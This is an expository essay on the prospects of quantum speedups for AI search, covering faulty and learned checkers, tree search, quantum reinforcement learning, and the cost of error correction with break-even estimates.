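Feedback from earlier results is harder to accommodate in a quantum search. AlphaEvolve's language model reads the scores of earlier programs before it writes new ones, and reading a score means measuring it, which ends the superposition. A quantum computer could speed up the search for a good proposal within one generation, stop, and start again with the new scores. The more often the model learns from results, the shorter each quantum run and the smaller its speedup. One could instead treat many generations of evolution as a single run, with the scores kept in superposition, but then every round of the quantum search would have to repeat the whole evolution twice.

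The consistency requirement also rules out a checker that sometimes does nothing when called. *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle* (Regev and Schiff, 2012) studies a checker that fails in this way at random. Such failures barely slow a classical search. In Grover's algorithm, a skipped check makes the following rounds turn the arrow backwards, until another skipped check reverses it again. The arrow wanders back and forth instead of climbing, and the square-root speedup disappears.

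Regev and Schiff proved that no quantum algorithm avoids this. If the checker fails with probability f, any blind quantum search of N candidates needs more than fN/(10(1 − f)) checks. For a trillion candidates and a failure rate of 1%, that is about a billion checks, compared with 785,000 for a perfect checker. For that many candidates, the minimum exceeds 785,000 when the checker fails more than about once in 127,000 calls.

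The theorem treats the checker as a black box that nobody can repair. If engineers have the checker's circuit, they can protect it with error correction like any other part of the computation and restore the speedup. Reversible errors, such as a small systematic deviation in each call, usually do no lasting harm either. Some quantum algorithms can also tolerate the random failures. Lolck, Mančinska and Paraashar (2024) proved in *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* that an algorithm making q calls to a perfect yes-or-no checker can be rebuilt to work with a faulty one, using roughly q³ calls. The rebuilt algorithm keeps its advantage if the classical method needs far more than q³ calls, but classical search needs only about q², so the advantage is lost there.

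### Which checkers qualify

A proof checker for machine-written mathematics is close to ideal for quantum search because it is deterministic, its code is available, and it needs nothing from the outside world. Engineers could build it as a reversible circuit, but the circuit would have a fixed length, so checking any proof would take as long as checking the longest one allowed.

Simulators qualify for the same reason. Doriguello (2026), in *Improved Quantum Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Under a Generative Model*, notes that anyone with a simulator's source code can convert it into a circuit whose size roughly matches the program's running time, then replace each classical gate with a quantum one. If the simulator uses random numbers, its possible outcomes become part of the superposition.

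A learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good a candidate is, also passes the formal test. Its mistakes are consistent, so they don't destroy the speedup, but amplification raises the probability of every accepted candidate alike, including those the model accepts by mistake. Suppose one proposal in a trillion is good, and the reward model accepts it but also wrongly accepts one in a billion. About 999 out of every 1,000 search results will then be wrong. A classical search with the same reward model would return the same proportion of wrong results but take longer. Cai and colleagues expect that general question answering would need a learned checker of this kind, since nobody supplies the right answer in advance.

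A laboratory cannot test a superposition of molecular designs, because an experiment on a molecule leaves traces in the instruments, the reagents and the air, and each trace acts as a measurement. A chemist can test a thousand molecules at once, but only in a thousand separate wells. Human judges cannot assess a superposition either, for the same reason, and they are also inconsistent. For drug discovery or for writing that has to please readers, a quantum search could at most use a simulation or a learned model of the real checker, and the search would be only as good as that substitute.

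### Searching trees

Many AI problems are shaped like a tree, where each game position or partial proof allows several next steps. A quantum computer finds a single correct sequence of m steps, with b options at each, in about √(b^m) rounds, as in the blind search through sequences of moves.

In most problems the number of options varies from one position to the next. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, and a player slides tiles into the empty square. There are four possible moves if that square is in the centre, three if it is on an edge and two if it is in a corner, an average of 2.67 over the nine squares. Earlier quantum tree searches allowed for the maximum of four moves everywhere. Wichert (2026), in *Beyond Worst-Case Branching*, shows that the number of search rounds depends on the average instead if the amplitude at each position is divided only among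 the moves possible there. For sequences of ten moves, this reduces the number of rounds from about 1,024 to about 135.

The result holds for a typical solution. A sequence that passes through positions with many options has a smaller amplitude and takes more rounds. Since nobody knows where the solution lies, the number of rounds has to be an estimate. Three options also don't fit evenly into qubits, and the simplest workaround raises the number to about 290 rounds.

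Wichert's method mainly corrects a disadvantage of earlier quantum searches. A classical program also tries only the moves that exist, so it has to search about 18,000 sequences instead of a million, and the quantum gain is still a square root. The 8-puzzle also has only 181,440 reachable positions, which a classical program that records the positions it has visited can list almost instantly.

Backtracking uses the structure of the tree better. A program that solves a Sudoku by backtracking fills in one cell at a time and abandons a partial solution as soon as it breaks a rule, which prunes everything that would have followed. A quantum version, also by Montanaro, takes on the order of √T × m^1.5 × log m steps, according to Wichert's summary, where T is the number of partial solutions in the pruned tree and m is its depth.

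If a problem has 60 yes-or-no choices and pruning leaves a billion partial solutions, the quantum version takes about 60 million steps, ignoring constant factors, which is roughly 17 times fewer than classical backtracking. If better pruning rules leave only a million partial solutions, the quantum version takes about 1.9 million steps, while the classical version takes about a million. As with a learned guide, improving the classical part reduces the quantum gain, and here it can eliminate it.

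Wichert argues that neither backtracking nor amplitude amplification is always better. Backtracking suits problems where dead ends show up early, such as Sudoku, satisfiability and graph colouring. In the 8-puzzle, partial solutions break no rules, so backtracking has nothing to prune, and he estimates it would take on the order of a hundred times as many steps as amplitude amplification.

Searching in stages can save more rounds if a checker can recognize a correct first half. With 40 yes-or-no choices, the search could then settle the first 20 in about 1,000 rounds and the other 20 in another 1,000. But if a heuristic can only narrow the first half down to several possibilities, the second search has to start from a superposition of them, and every one of its rounds has to repeat the first search. Wichert finds that the numbers of rounds then multiply, and the total is no better than the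 million or so rounds of the plain search.

He suggests instead using a heuristic to pick the most promising move at some levels of the tree, and quantum search for the remaining levels. In the 8-puzzle, the heuristic could be the total distance of the tiles from their proper places. If it picks four of ten moves, about 360 sequences remain, and searching them takes about 19 rounds. But a single wrong pick may cause the search to miss the solution.

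### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, observes what happens and sometimes receives a reward. When rewards are rare, it has to search through sequences of actions to find one that earns a reward before it can learn from success.

*Quantum-enhanced machine learning* (Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel, 2016) describes learning as an exchange of messages between an agent and an environment, either of which can be classical or quantum. It proves that if the environment is classical, or if anything records the messages, some classical agent can collect rewards just as efficiently as any quantum agent. In either case, a quantum computer may shorten the agent's calculations, but it can't reduce the number of actions the agent has to try.

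Even a quantum environment usually prevents a speedup, because it keeps a record of what the agent did. A longer version of the work, *Framework for learning agents in quantum environments* (2015), explains that the agent can't access or erase this record, so the superposition of different actions is lost. The main exceptions are artificial environments and an agent's own internal model of the world.

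Dunjko and colleagues give a method for the exceptions. It requires a deterministic environment that resets after a fixed number of steps. For example, an agent in a maze might take ten steps, each in any of four directions, with only one of the roughly one million possible sequences reaching the goal.

1. The agent uses Grover's algorithm to find the rewarded sequence, in about 800 rounds.
2. It plays this sequence once in the ordinary way to see what it observes along the route.
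3. It simulates a classical learning agent internally, restarting until the simulated agent happens to go through exactly this successful attempt.
4. It hands control to the simulated agent, which then learns as if it had been extremely lucky.

The number of attempts falls to about its square root. The last two steps matter because an agent should learn which action suits each situation, and a memorized list of moves doesn't help when the maze changes.

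Hamann and Wölk's "hybrid agent" of 2022 applies the quantum search throughout training. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (Sefrin, Radons and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A classical policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, determines how likely each sequence of actions is. The quantum computer prepares the sequences with matching amplitudes, amplifies the rewarded ones and measures one of them. The agent then plays that sequence in the ordinary way and updates the policy if the sequence earns a reward. Because the policy guiding the amplification improves during training, the quantum advantage is greatest at the start and then shrinks.

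An agent that learns quickly may do worse than an untrained one if the rewards change after it has settled on one route. Sefrin and colleagues made the hybrid agent gradually forget what it had learned, and compared it with a classical agent in simulated mazes whose rewards changed over time. The modified agent adapted quickly and had a higher average success rate. It still had to query the maze in superposition, which would not work in a real building.

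Physical experiments have so far tested the principle on very small problems. In 2021, Saggio and colleagues demonstrated the hybrid agent's faster learning on a nanophotonic processor, a chip that computes with light. The speedup depends on an environment that exchanges quantum states with the agent, and the experiment used one built to do so.

Su, Shresthamali and Kondo (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Quantum Reinforcement Learning on NISQ Devices with Dynamic-Circuit Qubit Reuse*, used an IBM processor for a problem with four states, two actions and three steps. An earlier design needed seven qubits for every step. Su and colleagues measured and reset the same seven qubits after each step, which reduced the total from 21 to seven, not counting those that stored the rewards. But they acknowledge that the measurements pick out one history at each step, so the computer never holds a superposition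 of complete action sequences. A square-root speedup in the number of sequences would require that superposition.

A robot in the real world has a classical environment, so the remaining option is to speed up the agent's own calculations. *Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Cunha, Ramôa and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that can observe only part of their situation and must work out probabilities from what they see. The speedup is less than quadratic and requires each variable to depend directly on only a few others. There is no speedup if the agent can observe everything.

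Much of the training of today's language models happens entirely in software. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A quantum computer could run such a checker in superposition. But running the model as a quantum circuit would take a lot of computation, and quantum search gains little on problems that the model already solves fairly often. It would therefore help mainly with problems far beyond the model's current ability, where classical training gets almost no successes to learn from.

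An agent can use a simulator to estimate averages as well as to look for successes, which allows a further kind of speedup. Doriguello analyses an agent that knows the possible states, actions and rewards but has to call a simulator to find out how likely each action is to lead to each state. If there are S states, A actions and H steps, and the agent's total reward may fall short of the best possible by at most ε, the best classical method needs about H³SA/ε² calls. Doriguello's quantum algorithm needs about H^2.5 × S√A/ε. The √A comes from a quantum search for the best action. The change from ε² to ε comes from a quantum method of estimating averages, which needs twice as many calls to double the precision instead of four times as many.

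With 1,000 states, 100 actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about ten billion classical calls and 32 million quantum ones, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The quantum count is about 300 times smaller, whether or not rewards are rare. But both counts grow in proportion to the number of states, because the method calculates a value for each state separately. If the states were the 2^1225 graphs of the earlier puzzle, neither version would be feasible, and a classical agent would instead use a neural network to generalize from the few states it had seen.

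## What error correction costs, and when a quantum search would finish first

The quantum searches described so far make fewer calls to a guide, a checker or a simulator, but each call takes much longer on a quantum computer. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021) at Google, which builds quantum computers, calculated how long a search must run before the smaller number of calls makes up for the slower hardware. Their paper, *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, concluded that a quadratic speedup would not let early error-corrected machines finish sooner than classical computers unless error correction improved greatly.

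### Why one reliable step is slow

The estimate assumes the surface code, the best-studied way to correct errors on superconducting chips. The code spreads one logical qubit over a square patch of physical qubits. Some hold the data, and the others repeatedly compare neighbouring data qubits, which detects errors without revealing the data. A classical program called a decoder then works out which errors probably occurred. Each round of comparisons takes about a microsecond.

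The width of the patch is called the code distance, and a wider patch can correct more errors. If physical operations fail about once in a thousand times, a computation with billions of steps needs a distance of about 30. The comparisons themselves are sometimes wrong, so the decoder needs about 30 rounds of them to determine the result of an operation reliably. Even an easy logical operation therefore takes about 30 microseconds.

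Toffoli gates, which carry out most of a checker's computation, are harder. The surface code can't perform them directly, so the computer has to prepare a special resource state for each gate, which the gate uses up. Newly made resource states contain too many errors, so a part of the computer called a factory distils several of them into one with fewer errors. In the design that Babbush and colleagues use, this takes 5.5 × 30 = 165 rounds, or about 170 microseconds, and the factory occupies about 130,000 physical qubits.

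A Toffoli gate with its third bit set to 1 does the same job as a NAND gate, and engineers can build any classical circuit from NAND gates. With a few transistors, an ordinary chip performs a NAND in well under a nanosecond, more than 170,000 times as fast as a quantum computer performs a Toffoli. The time multiplied by the amount of hardware used is about ten billion times as large for the Toffoli.

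Most of the delay comes from error correction, not the qubits. A superconducting chip might eventually complete a round of comparisons in 100 nanoseconds. Allowing a microsecond per round for the decoder multiplies the time by ten, repeating the rounds multiplies it by 30, and distillation multiplies it by 5.5. A Toffoli gate therefore takes about 1,700 times as long as one round on the bare hardware. All three factors could be reduced.

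### What newer designs change

Some designs already take less than the 170 microseconds. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives about 85 microseconds for a single factory, mainly because it assumes a code distance of 17. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to speed up quantum computers, assumes that factories can keep up with demand, so a gate takes only as many rounds as the code distance. At a distance of 25, that is 25 microseconds.

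Real circuits don't always reach that speed. McArdle and colleagues calculate that adding two 33-bit numbers takes 1.6 milliseconds in a recent design for breaking encryption, or about 50 microseconds per Toffoli gate. A classical processor does the addition in less than a nanosecond. A circuit that performs many gates in parallel could reduce the quantum time to about 20 microseconds, but it needs about seven times as many Toffoli gates and many more qubits and factories.

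Adding qubits cannot remove the delay altogether, because at many points the computer has to measure a qubit, decode the result and use it to choose the next operation. The time this takes, called the reaction time, limits how quickly a machine can perform gates that depend on one another. McArdle and colleagues assume a reaction time of one microsecond. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), a design for breaking encryption with 100,000 physical qubits, assumes ten rounds of error correction, which take at least ten microseconds. If reaction time were the only limit, a chain of Toffoli gates would run about 17 to 170 times faster than Babbush and colleagues assumed.

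The extra speed takes a great deal of hardware. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) quotes an earlier estimate that a computation with 100 logical qubits and 100 million T gates would take four hours with 55,000 physical qubits, 22 minutes with 120,000, and one second with 330 million. (A T gate is simpler than a Toffoli gate but also uses up a resource state. One Toffoli gate takes about four T gates.)

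Machines made of atoms or ions are slower. In the neutral-atom design of *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), a Toffoli gate would take 120 to 230 rounds at a code distance of 18. If a round takes a millisecond, that is between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds, roughly a thousand times longer than 170 microseconds. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026) describes machines that would perform one million or ten million T gates a day. A Toffoli gate made from four T gates would take them 350 or 35 milliseconds, respectively.

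Atoms partly make up for this because lasers can move them, so a machine can bring two patches together and operate on all the matching pairs of qubits at once. Such operations need only a few rounds of error correction, rather than a number that grows with the code distance. McArdle and colleagues compare two designs for breaking the same encryption key. A round takes about 900 times longer in the neutral-atom design than in the superconducting one, but the whole computation takes only 18 times longer. Experiments are still far from such speeds. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports an average of 0.66 milliseconds for an operation between two logical qubits and 42 milliseconds for a full layer of logical operations, including measurement, though its experiments were mostly not optimized for speed.

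Another method, called cultivation, reduces the qubits and time needed to make resource states. It grows a single state in a small patch, tests it repeatedly and discards the failures. Mehta, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *The practical cost of magic state cultivation* that earlier estimates had relied on a final measurement that would destroy the state. Without that measurement, the total requirement in qubits and time rises by about 10% for one commonly used error rate, but it is 3.7 times higher for a stricter target and about five times higher for another version of the method.

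Much of the recent progress has been in reducing the number of qubits a machine needs. The method in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) needs fewer than a million physical qubits and just under a week, whereas a 2019 design needed 20 million qubits and eight hours. Newer codes that pack many logical qubits into one block save even more qubits, but McArdle and colleagues expect them to lengthen running times, at least at first. Smaller machines may arrive sooner, but their usefulness for search depends mainly on how fast they run.

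### The break-even time

The formula that Babbush and colleagues derive has five quantities:

- M is the number of calls the quantum algorithm makes.
- d is the degree of the speedup, which means that the classical algorithm needs M^d calls. A quadratic speedup has d = 2. (The code distance is a different quantity, although the literature uses the same letter.)
- t_Q is the time of one quantum call.
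- t_C is the time of one classical call on a single processor core.
- S is the factor by which running on many cores speeds up the classical algorithm. If the work divides perfectly, S is the number of cores.

The quantum algorithm takes M × t_Q in total, and the classical one takes M^d × t_C / S. The two times are equal when M^(d−1) = t_Q S / t_C. Solving for M and multiplying by t_Q gives the break-even time:

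T* = t_Q × (t_Q S / t_C)^(1/(d−1)).

The classical computer finishes first on any problem that takes the quantum computer less time than T*. For a quadratic speedup, T* = t_Q² S / t_C. The quantum call time is squared because slower calls mean that a larger problem is needed to break even, and each call on that problem also takes longer. Doubling the number of classical cores doubles the break-even time. A checker with ten times as many steps takes ten times longer on both machines, which also makes the break-even time ten times longer.

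The simplest example is a checker that needs only 100 Toffoli gates, fewer than almost any useful checker would. A quantum call takes 100 × 170 microseconds = 17 milliseconds. Babbush and colleagues assume that a classical core takes one clock cycle for each Toffoli gate, so a classical call takes 33 nanoseconds. This favours the quantum computer, because a classical core can do in one cycle work that would take thousands of Toffoli gates. The break-even time is then (0.017 s)² / (33 × 10^−9 s), or about 2.4 hours. By then the quantum computer has made about 515,000 calls and the classical core about 270 billion, each enough for a blind search through 38 yes-or-no choices.

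A single core is a weak comparison, because blind search divides easily among many cores and the quantum computer would probably need thousands of cores just to decode its errors. If 3,000 cores did the search instead, the break-even time would rise to about ten months, which Babbush and colleagues round to a year, and the search would have to cover at least 61 choices.

Their more realistic example is simulated annealing, a widely used classical method that makes random changes to a candidate and accepts most improvements and some changes for the worse, to avoid getting stuck. The test problem has 512 spins, each pointing up or down, with a random preference between every pair to point the same way or opposite ways. The goal is to satisfy these preferences as well as possible. One quantum step takes about 2,600 Toffoli gates, or 440 milliseconds, while a step in well-written classical code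 takes seven nanoseconds. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would break even with one classical core after (0.44 s)² / (7 × 10^−9 s), or about 320 days.

The classical program would have taken 4 × 10^15 steps by then. Most problems with 512 spins need far fewer, so it would finish them long before the quantum computer caught up. A larger problem might need that many steps, but each quantum step would also take longer.

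A larger speedup makes the break-even time much shorter. For d = 4, the exponent 1/(d−1) is one third. The ratio t_Q / t_C is about 63 million, and its cube root is about 400, so the quantum search breaks even after about 400 × 0.44 seconds, or just under three minutes.

| Degree of speedup | Break-even against one core | Against 1,000 cores | Against a million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
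| d = 3 | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| d = 4 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Nobody expects a quantum version of simulated annealing to reach d = 4, though some other problems have algorithms with speedups of that size. Only the first row applies to search by amplitude amplification.

### Checkers for real searches

The 50-point graph puzzle has an unusually simple checker. A graph contains a loop of four exactly when some pair of points shares two neighbours, and it contains a triangle exactly when two connected points share a neighbour. The checker can therefore test each of the 1,225 pairs against the 48 other points. At about two Toffoli gates per test, it needs roughly 118,000 gates per check, which take the quantum computer 20 seconds. A classical core can compare all the neighbours of two points in a few clock cycles, so it needs about a microsecond per graph.

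The formula for a quadratic speedup puts break-even at about 13 years against one classical core, or 13,000 years against a thousand. AlphaEvolve gave each of its search programs about 100 seconds. In that time the quantum computer could check five graphs, while one classical core could check about 100 million. Amplifying a good guide would not help at this timescale, and running the guide would make each round even longer.

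Bitcoin mining is a better test of blind search because it has no known pattern to exploit. Miners repeatedly change a block of data until a scrambling function, applied twice, returns a number below a target. Dallaire-Demers, whose work received funding from BTQ Technologies, calculated the full resources needed to do this with Grover's algorithm. Each round of the algorithm takes about 300,000 T gates. At four T gates per Toffoli gate and 170 microseconds per Toffoli, one round would take about 13 seconds if the gates ran one after another.

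Bitcoin adds a new block about every ten minutes, so a quantum miner cannot run one search for longer and would have to divide the work among many machines. This speeds up Grover's algorithm only by the square root of the number of machines. Dallaire-Demers estimates that mining at the difficulty of January 2025 would take about 10^23 physical qubits and 10^25 watts. The existing network runs on about 15 gigawatts, or 1.5 × 10^10 watts. Even an artificially easy version, which takes about four billion classical tries, would need around 100 million qubits and ten gigawatts. A modern mining machine uses less than a tenth of a joule to make that many tries. Better hardware could change these figures by large factors, but a deadline of minutes is a serious problem for any quadratic speedup.

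### A neural network as the checker

A learned checker is far larger, since the quantum computer has to run a whole neural network as a reversible circuit. A network that is small by current standards might perform 10^9 multiplications of eight-bit numbers for each candidate, about as much work as a language model with a billion weights does for each word or part of a word it writes. Adding two n-bit numbers takes n − 1 Toffoli gates, according to *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers by the school method takes about eight additions, or roughly 64 Toffoli gates.

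The network then needs 6.4 × 10^10 gates. Running one after another at 170 microseconds each, they take 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about four months, to evaluate a single candidate once. This excludes adding up the products and applying the network's other operations, and running the circuit backwards would roughly double the time. A language model used as the guide would take four months for every token (a word or part of a word), so writing a 100-token program would take about 35 years. Each round of amplitude amplification would then repeat that work twice.

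A classical core that performs one multiplication per clock cycle runs the same network in a third of a second. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would take about 11 million years to break even with that one core. Even for a tiny network of 10,000 multiplications, which the quantum computer could run in under two minutes, breaking even would take more than a century.

Most of the multiplications within a layer of a neural network are independent and can run at the same time, which is why graphics processors (GPUs) run neural networks so fast. A quantum computer could also run them in parallel if it had enough factories. Cutting the time from four months to one second would take about 11 million factories. At 130,000 physical qubits each, the factories alone would need 1.4 trillion qubits. Even then, the break-even time against a single high-end GPU would be 12 days, because the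 GPU can perform the same multiplications in about a microsecond.

More efficient arithmetic, smaller numbers and faster gates would all reduce these figures, but they are so high that a quadratic speedup still looks too small to make up for running a large learned checker on quantum hardware. Proof checkers and simple simulators are more promising because they can be much smaller. In a system like AlphaEvolve, only the inner search would therefore be a candidate for quantum hardware.

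### Counting cost as well as time

Babbush and colleagues leave it open how many classical cores to compare with one quantum computer. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, settle this by price. They ask how many operations one dollar buys in one second on each kind of machine, and arrive at a quantum slowdown of about 10^13. It is the product of three factors:

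- Quantum gates are about 1,000 times slower than classical arithmetic operations.
- Error correction makes them another 100 times slower.
- A dollar buys about 100 million times as much parallel computing on GPUs.

On cloud services, IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit processor, and Rigetti charged about $1.30. Gundlach and colleagues assume a clock speed of two million steps per second, which error correction reduces to about 20,000. Allowing for some parallel operations, they estimate that a dollar buys about 10^5 reliable quantum operations. An Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI, performs up to 2 × 10^15 operations per second and rents for two to four dollars an hour, so a dollar buys about 10^18 operations.

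For a search through x candidates, a classical computer needs about x steps and a quantum computer about √x, each of which counts as 10^13 classical steps. The two are equal when 10^13 × √x = x, so x = 10^26, roughly the number of combinations of 86 yes-or-no choices. Below that size, the classical search is better value. Above it, the quantum search is better in principle, but it needs at least 10^13 steps, which would take about 16 years at 20,000 steps per second. The model therefore also includes a one-month time limit for most tasks. It assumes that both quantum and classical hardware will keep improving at recent rates.

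Gundlach and colleagues apply the model to two kinds of search in AI. One is hyperparameter search, which looks for the best settings for training a model, such as how large a correction to make after each mistake. They find that a quantum computer would have an advantage only in searches with about 10^24 experiments, while the largest search they know of had several hundred. The search would also have to get the same result every time it tested the same settings.

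In action selection, a reinforcement-learning agent looks for the action with the highest expected reward. A quantum search would be worthwhile here only if the agent had more than 10^20 possible actions, which Gundlach and colleagues consider impractical for any problem they can foresee.

They are a little more hopeful about searching directly for the weights of a network in which each weight can take only two values. The number of combinations would easily exceed 10^26. But the quantum computer also has to finish the search, and with only 200 such weights, Grover's algorithm would need about 10^30 rounds.

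### How the estimates could change

The weakest number in the model is the factor of 100 million for parallel hardware per dollar. It compares a mass-produced chip with rented prototypes that are too small to run any of these searches. Prices for early machines are a poor guide to what a mature quantum industry would charge, and they strongly affect the result because the break-even size is the square of the slowdown. If quantum computing became a thousand times cheaper, the slowdown would fall to 10^10 and the break-even size to 10^20. If we ignored price and parallel hardware, the slowdown would be 10^5 and the break-even size 10^10.

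Blind search is ideal for parallel hardware, though, so ignoring that hardware would be unfair to classical computers. The 100-gate checker of Babbush and colleagues has a slowdown of about 515,000 against one core, which would rise to 10^13 against about 20 million cores. The two papers' estimates for quantum hardware are thus fairly close, and differ mainly in how much classical hardware they use for comparison. Twenty million cores is a lot, but AI companies are already buying computing power on an enormous scale.

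Gundlach and colleagues also tested how much their assumptions affected the year in which Grover's algorithm would first have an advantage. Assumptions more favourable to quantum computers made little difference, but less favourable ones could delay the advantage considerably. The researchers attribute this mainly to the one-month limit on running time.

Faster error correction is the most important thing that could change the conclusion. The break-even time grows with the square of the quantum call time, so gates that are ten times faster reduce it a hundredfold. For the annealing problem against 1,000 classical cores, Babbush and colleagues calculated a break-even time of 880 years with gates that take 170 microseconds. They found that it would fall to 8.8 years with gates ten times faster, 32 days with gates 100 times faster, and 7.7 hours with gates 1,000 times faster.

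Making Toffoli gates ten to a hundred times faster seems possible with enough factories and qubits. A thousandfold speedup would bring each gate down to 0.17 microseconds, well below the reaction times that current designs assume. Babbush and colleagues think this would probably take a major breakthrough. Even then, the break-even time for annealing would rise back to 320 days against a million classical cores.

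Photonic quantum computers, which use particles of light as qubits, might provide such a breakthrough. Their physical operations can run at around a billion per second, as fast as a classical clock. But McArdle and colleagues note that the machine may have to slow down for the decoder to keep up, and a logical gate would still take many physical operations. Gundlach and colleagues accept that photonic machines could weaken their conclusion, but leave them out of the model because they consider the drawbacks too poorly understood.

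GPUs might also stop improving, perhaps in the 2030s. That would give quantum computers time to catch up, but it wouldn't narrow the gap by itself. Developers could still buy more GPUs, and other classical technologies, such as chips that compute with light, might replace them.

The calculations also cover only algorithms whose speedup researchers can state in advance. Experiments showed that many of the best classical methods, including neural networks, work, but researchers cannot yet run such experiments on large error-corrected quantum computers. Once they can, they might discover quantum methods that work much better than theory can currently show. That hope is reasonable, but there is no evidence yet that it will come true for the searches AI systems run.

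Later work has mostly supported Babbush and colleagues on quadratic speedups. Dallaire-Demers cites two analyses that found no practical advantage at realistic sizes, one of Grover's algorithm with exact constants and one of attacks on lattice-based encryption. Ralli, Weaving and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field*, although they propose a search with a quadratic speedup themselves. Their method starts from the best answer a classical chemistry program has found and uses Grover's algorithm to look for a better one. They treat Grover's quadratic speedup as a baseline that quantum algorithms making better use of a problem's structure should beat.

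## Problems with structure: speedups beyond the square root, and better classical rivals

With a speedup larger than quadratic, a quantum computer would overtake a classical one much sooner. In the example of Babbush and colleagues, this happens within minutes for a fourth-degree speedup, but takes most of a year for a quadratic one. The theorem of Bennett and colleagues does not rule out larger speedups, because it covers only blind search, where each call reveals very little. In some problems the answer affects the whole search space, so each call can reveal much more.

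In *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list problems for which they see good evidence of a speedup greater than quadratic. Apart from simulating physical systems and some linear algebra, most entries involve hidden periods, error-correcting codes, weak patterns in noisy data or energy landscapes. They warn that starting from an important practical problem and looking for a quantum algorithm seldom works, because large speedups depend on very specific mathematical structure that most practical problems lack. They recommend instead starting from a problem with a known speedup and looking for uses.

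### Hidden periods

Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers by finding a period. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4, which are 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders.

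A quantum computer prepares a superposition of all positions in the sequence, calculates the remainder for each position and measures the result. If it measures a remainder of 4, the superposition then contains only positions 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, counting from 0. A step called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes cancel at all but a few evenly spaced results. With 16 positions and a period of 4, a second measurement can return only 0, 4, 8 or 12, whichever remainder was measured earlier. A few such results are enough to work out the period.

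This works because a period is a property of the whole sequence. Changing the period changes nearly every remainder, whereas moving the accepted candidate in a blind search changes the result for only two candidates. The largest number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored with the best classical method has 829 bits and took about 2,700 core-years. That method's running time grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length, while the running time of Shor's algorithm grows only as a fixed power.

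The method does not extend easily to other hidden patterns. A similar approach could in principle decide whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points, but Kammerlander and colleagues cite strong negative results for the straightforward versions. There is also no reason to expect a period in the scores of programs or molecules, so the speedup from Shor's algorithm is little evidence that quantum computers would speed up the searches AI systems run.

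### A quantum walk through an energy landscape

*Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026) studies a problem much closer to ordinary optimization. Like the annealing problem of Babbush and colleagues, it has n spins with random pairwise preferences, but each spin also has a random preference of its own. The better a configuration satisfies these preferences, the lower its energy. The task is to sample configurations with probability proportional to e^(−βE), where E is the energy and a larger β favours low energies more strongly.

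The usual classical method is a Markov chain, which repeatedly proposes a new configuration. It accepts the proposal if the energy falls, and otherwise accepts it with probability e^(−βΔE), where ΔE is the increase. The chain needs roughly 1/δ steps, where δ, the "spectral gap", measures how quickly the chain's state stops depending on where it started. A quantum walk carries out the proposals and acceptances in superposition and needs roughly 1/√δ steps. If δ is one in a million, the walk needs about a thousand steps instead of a million.

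Earlier quantum walks used proposals from classical chains, such as flipping one spin at a time, so their speedup was at most quadratic. Incudini and Mazzola generate proposals with a simulated quantum process. The computer simulates how the spins would evolve from the current configuration over a random length of time in a sideways magnetic field, which makes them flip in superposition. The proposed configuration can differ in many spins and still have a similar energy, which gives it a fair chance of acceptance. An earlier method also used such proposals but measured each one before deciding whether to accept it, whereas the new walk keeps both the proposal and the decision in superposition.

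In their calculations, quantum proposals alone reduced the number of steps to about its cube root. The walk then takes the square root of that, for a sixth-degree speedup overall. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion classical steps become 10,000 with quantum proposals alone and 100 with the walk added.

Incudini and Mazzola also worked out the error-corrected circuits and compared them with an FPGA, a chip that can be configured for a single task. The FPGA takes about 0.3 microseconds per classical step. A quantum walk with classical proposals would break even after about 1,000 years, and one with quantum proposals in less than a day.

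The evidence for this scaling comes from very small systems. Incudini and Mazzola calculated the chains exactly for 3 to 10 spins, with 100 random examples of each size, and fitted growth curves to the results for 5 to 10 spins. Ten spins have only 1,024 configurations. The estimated break-even point lies well beyond that range, so the estimate assumes that the trend continues.

The estimate of less than a day also assumes that a physical operation takes 20 nanoseconds, which the paper calls optimistic, and that enough resource states are always available. By the break-even formula, operations ten times slower would make the break-even time for a sixth-degree speedup about 16 times longer, or roughly two weeks, while a thousand times as much classical hardware would make it only about four times longer. A speedup this large, if real, would therefore remain useful under considerably less favorable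 hardware assumptions.

I would be more concerned about the choice of classical rival.

At this temperature, the better of the two classical chains in the comparison proposes a completely random configuration at every step. Between 3 and 50 spins, the number of steps it needs and the number of configurations both grow by about 14 orders of magnitude, so it scales about as badly as listing every configuration. The comparison leaves out parallel tempering, a common method that runs copies of the system at several temperatures and swaps configurations between them. For n spins, the number of steps the quantum walk needs grows roughly as 2^(n/6). If the number for a better classical method grew as 2^(n/3), the quantum speedup would be only quadratic.

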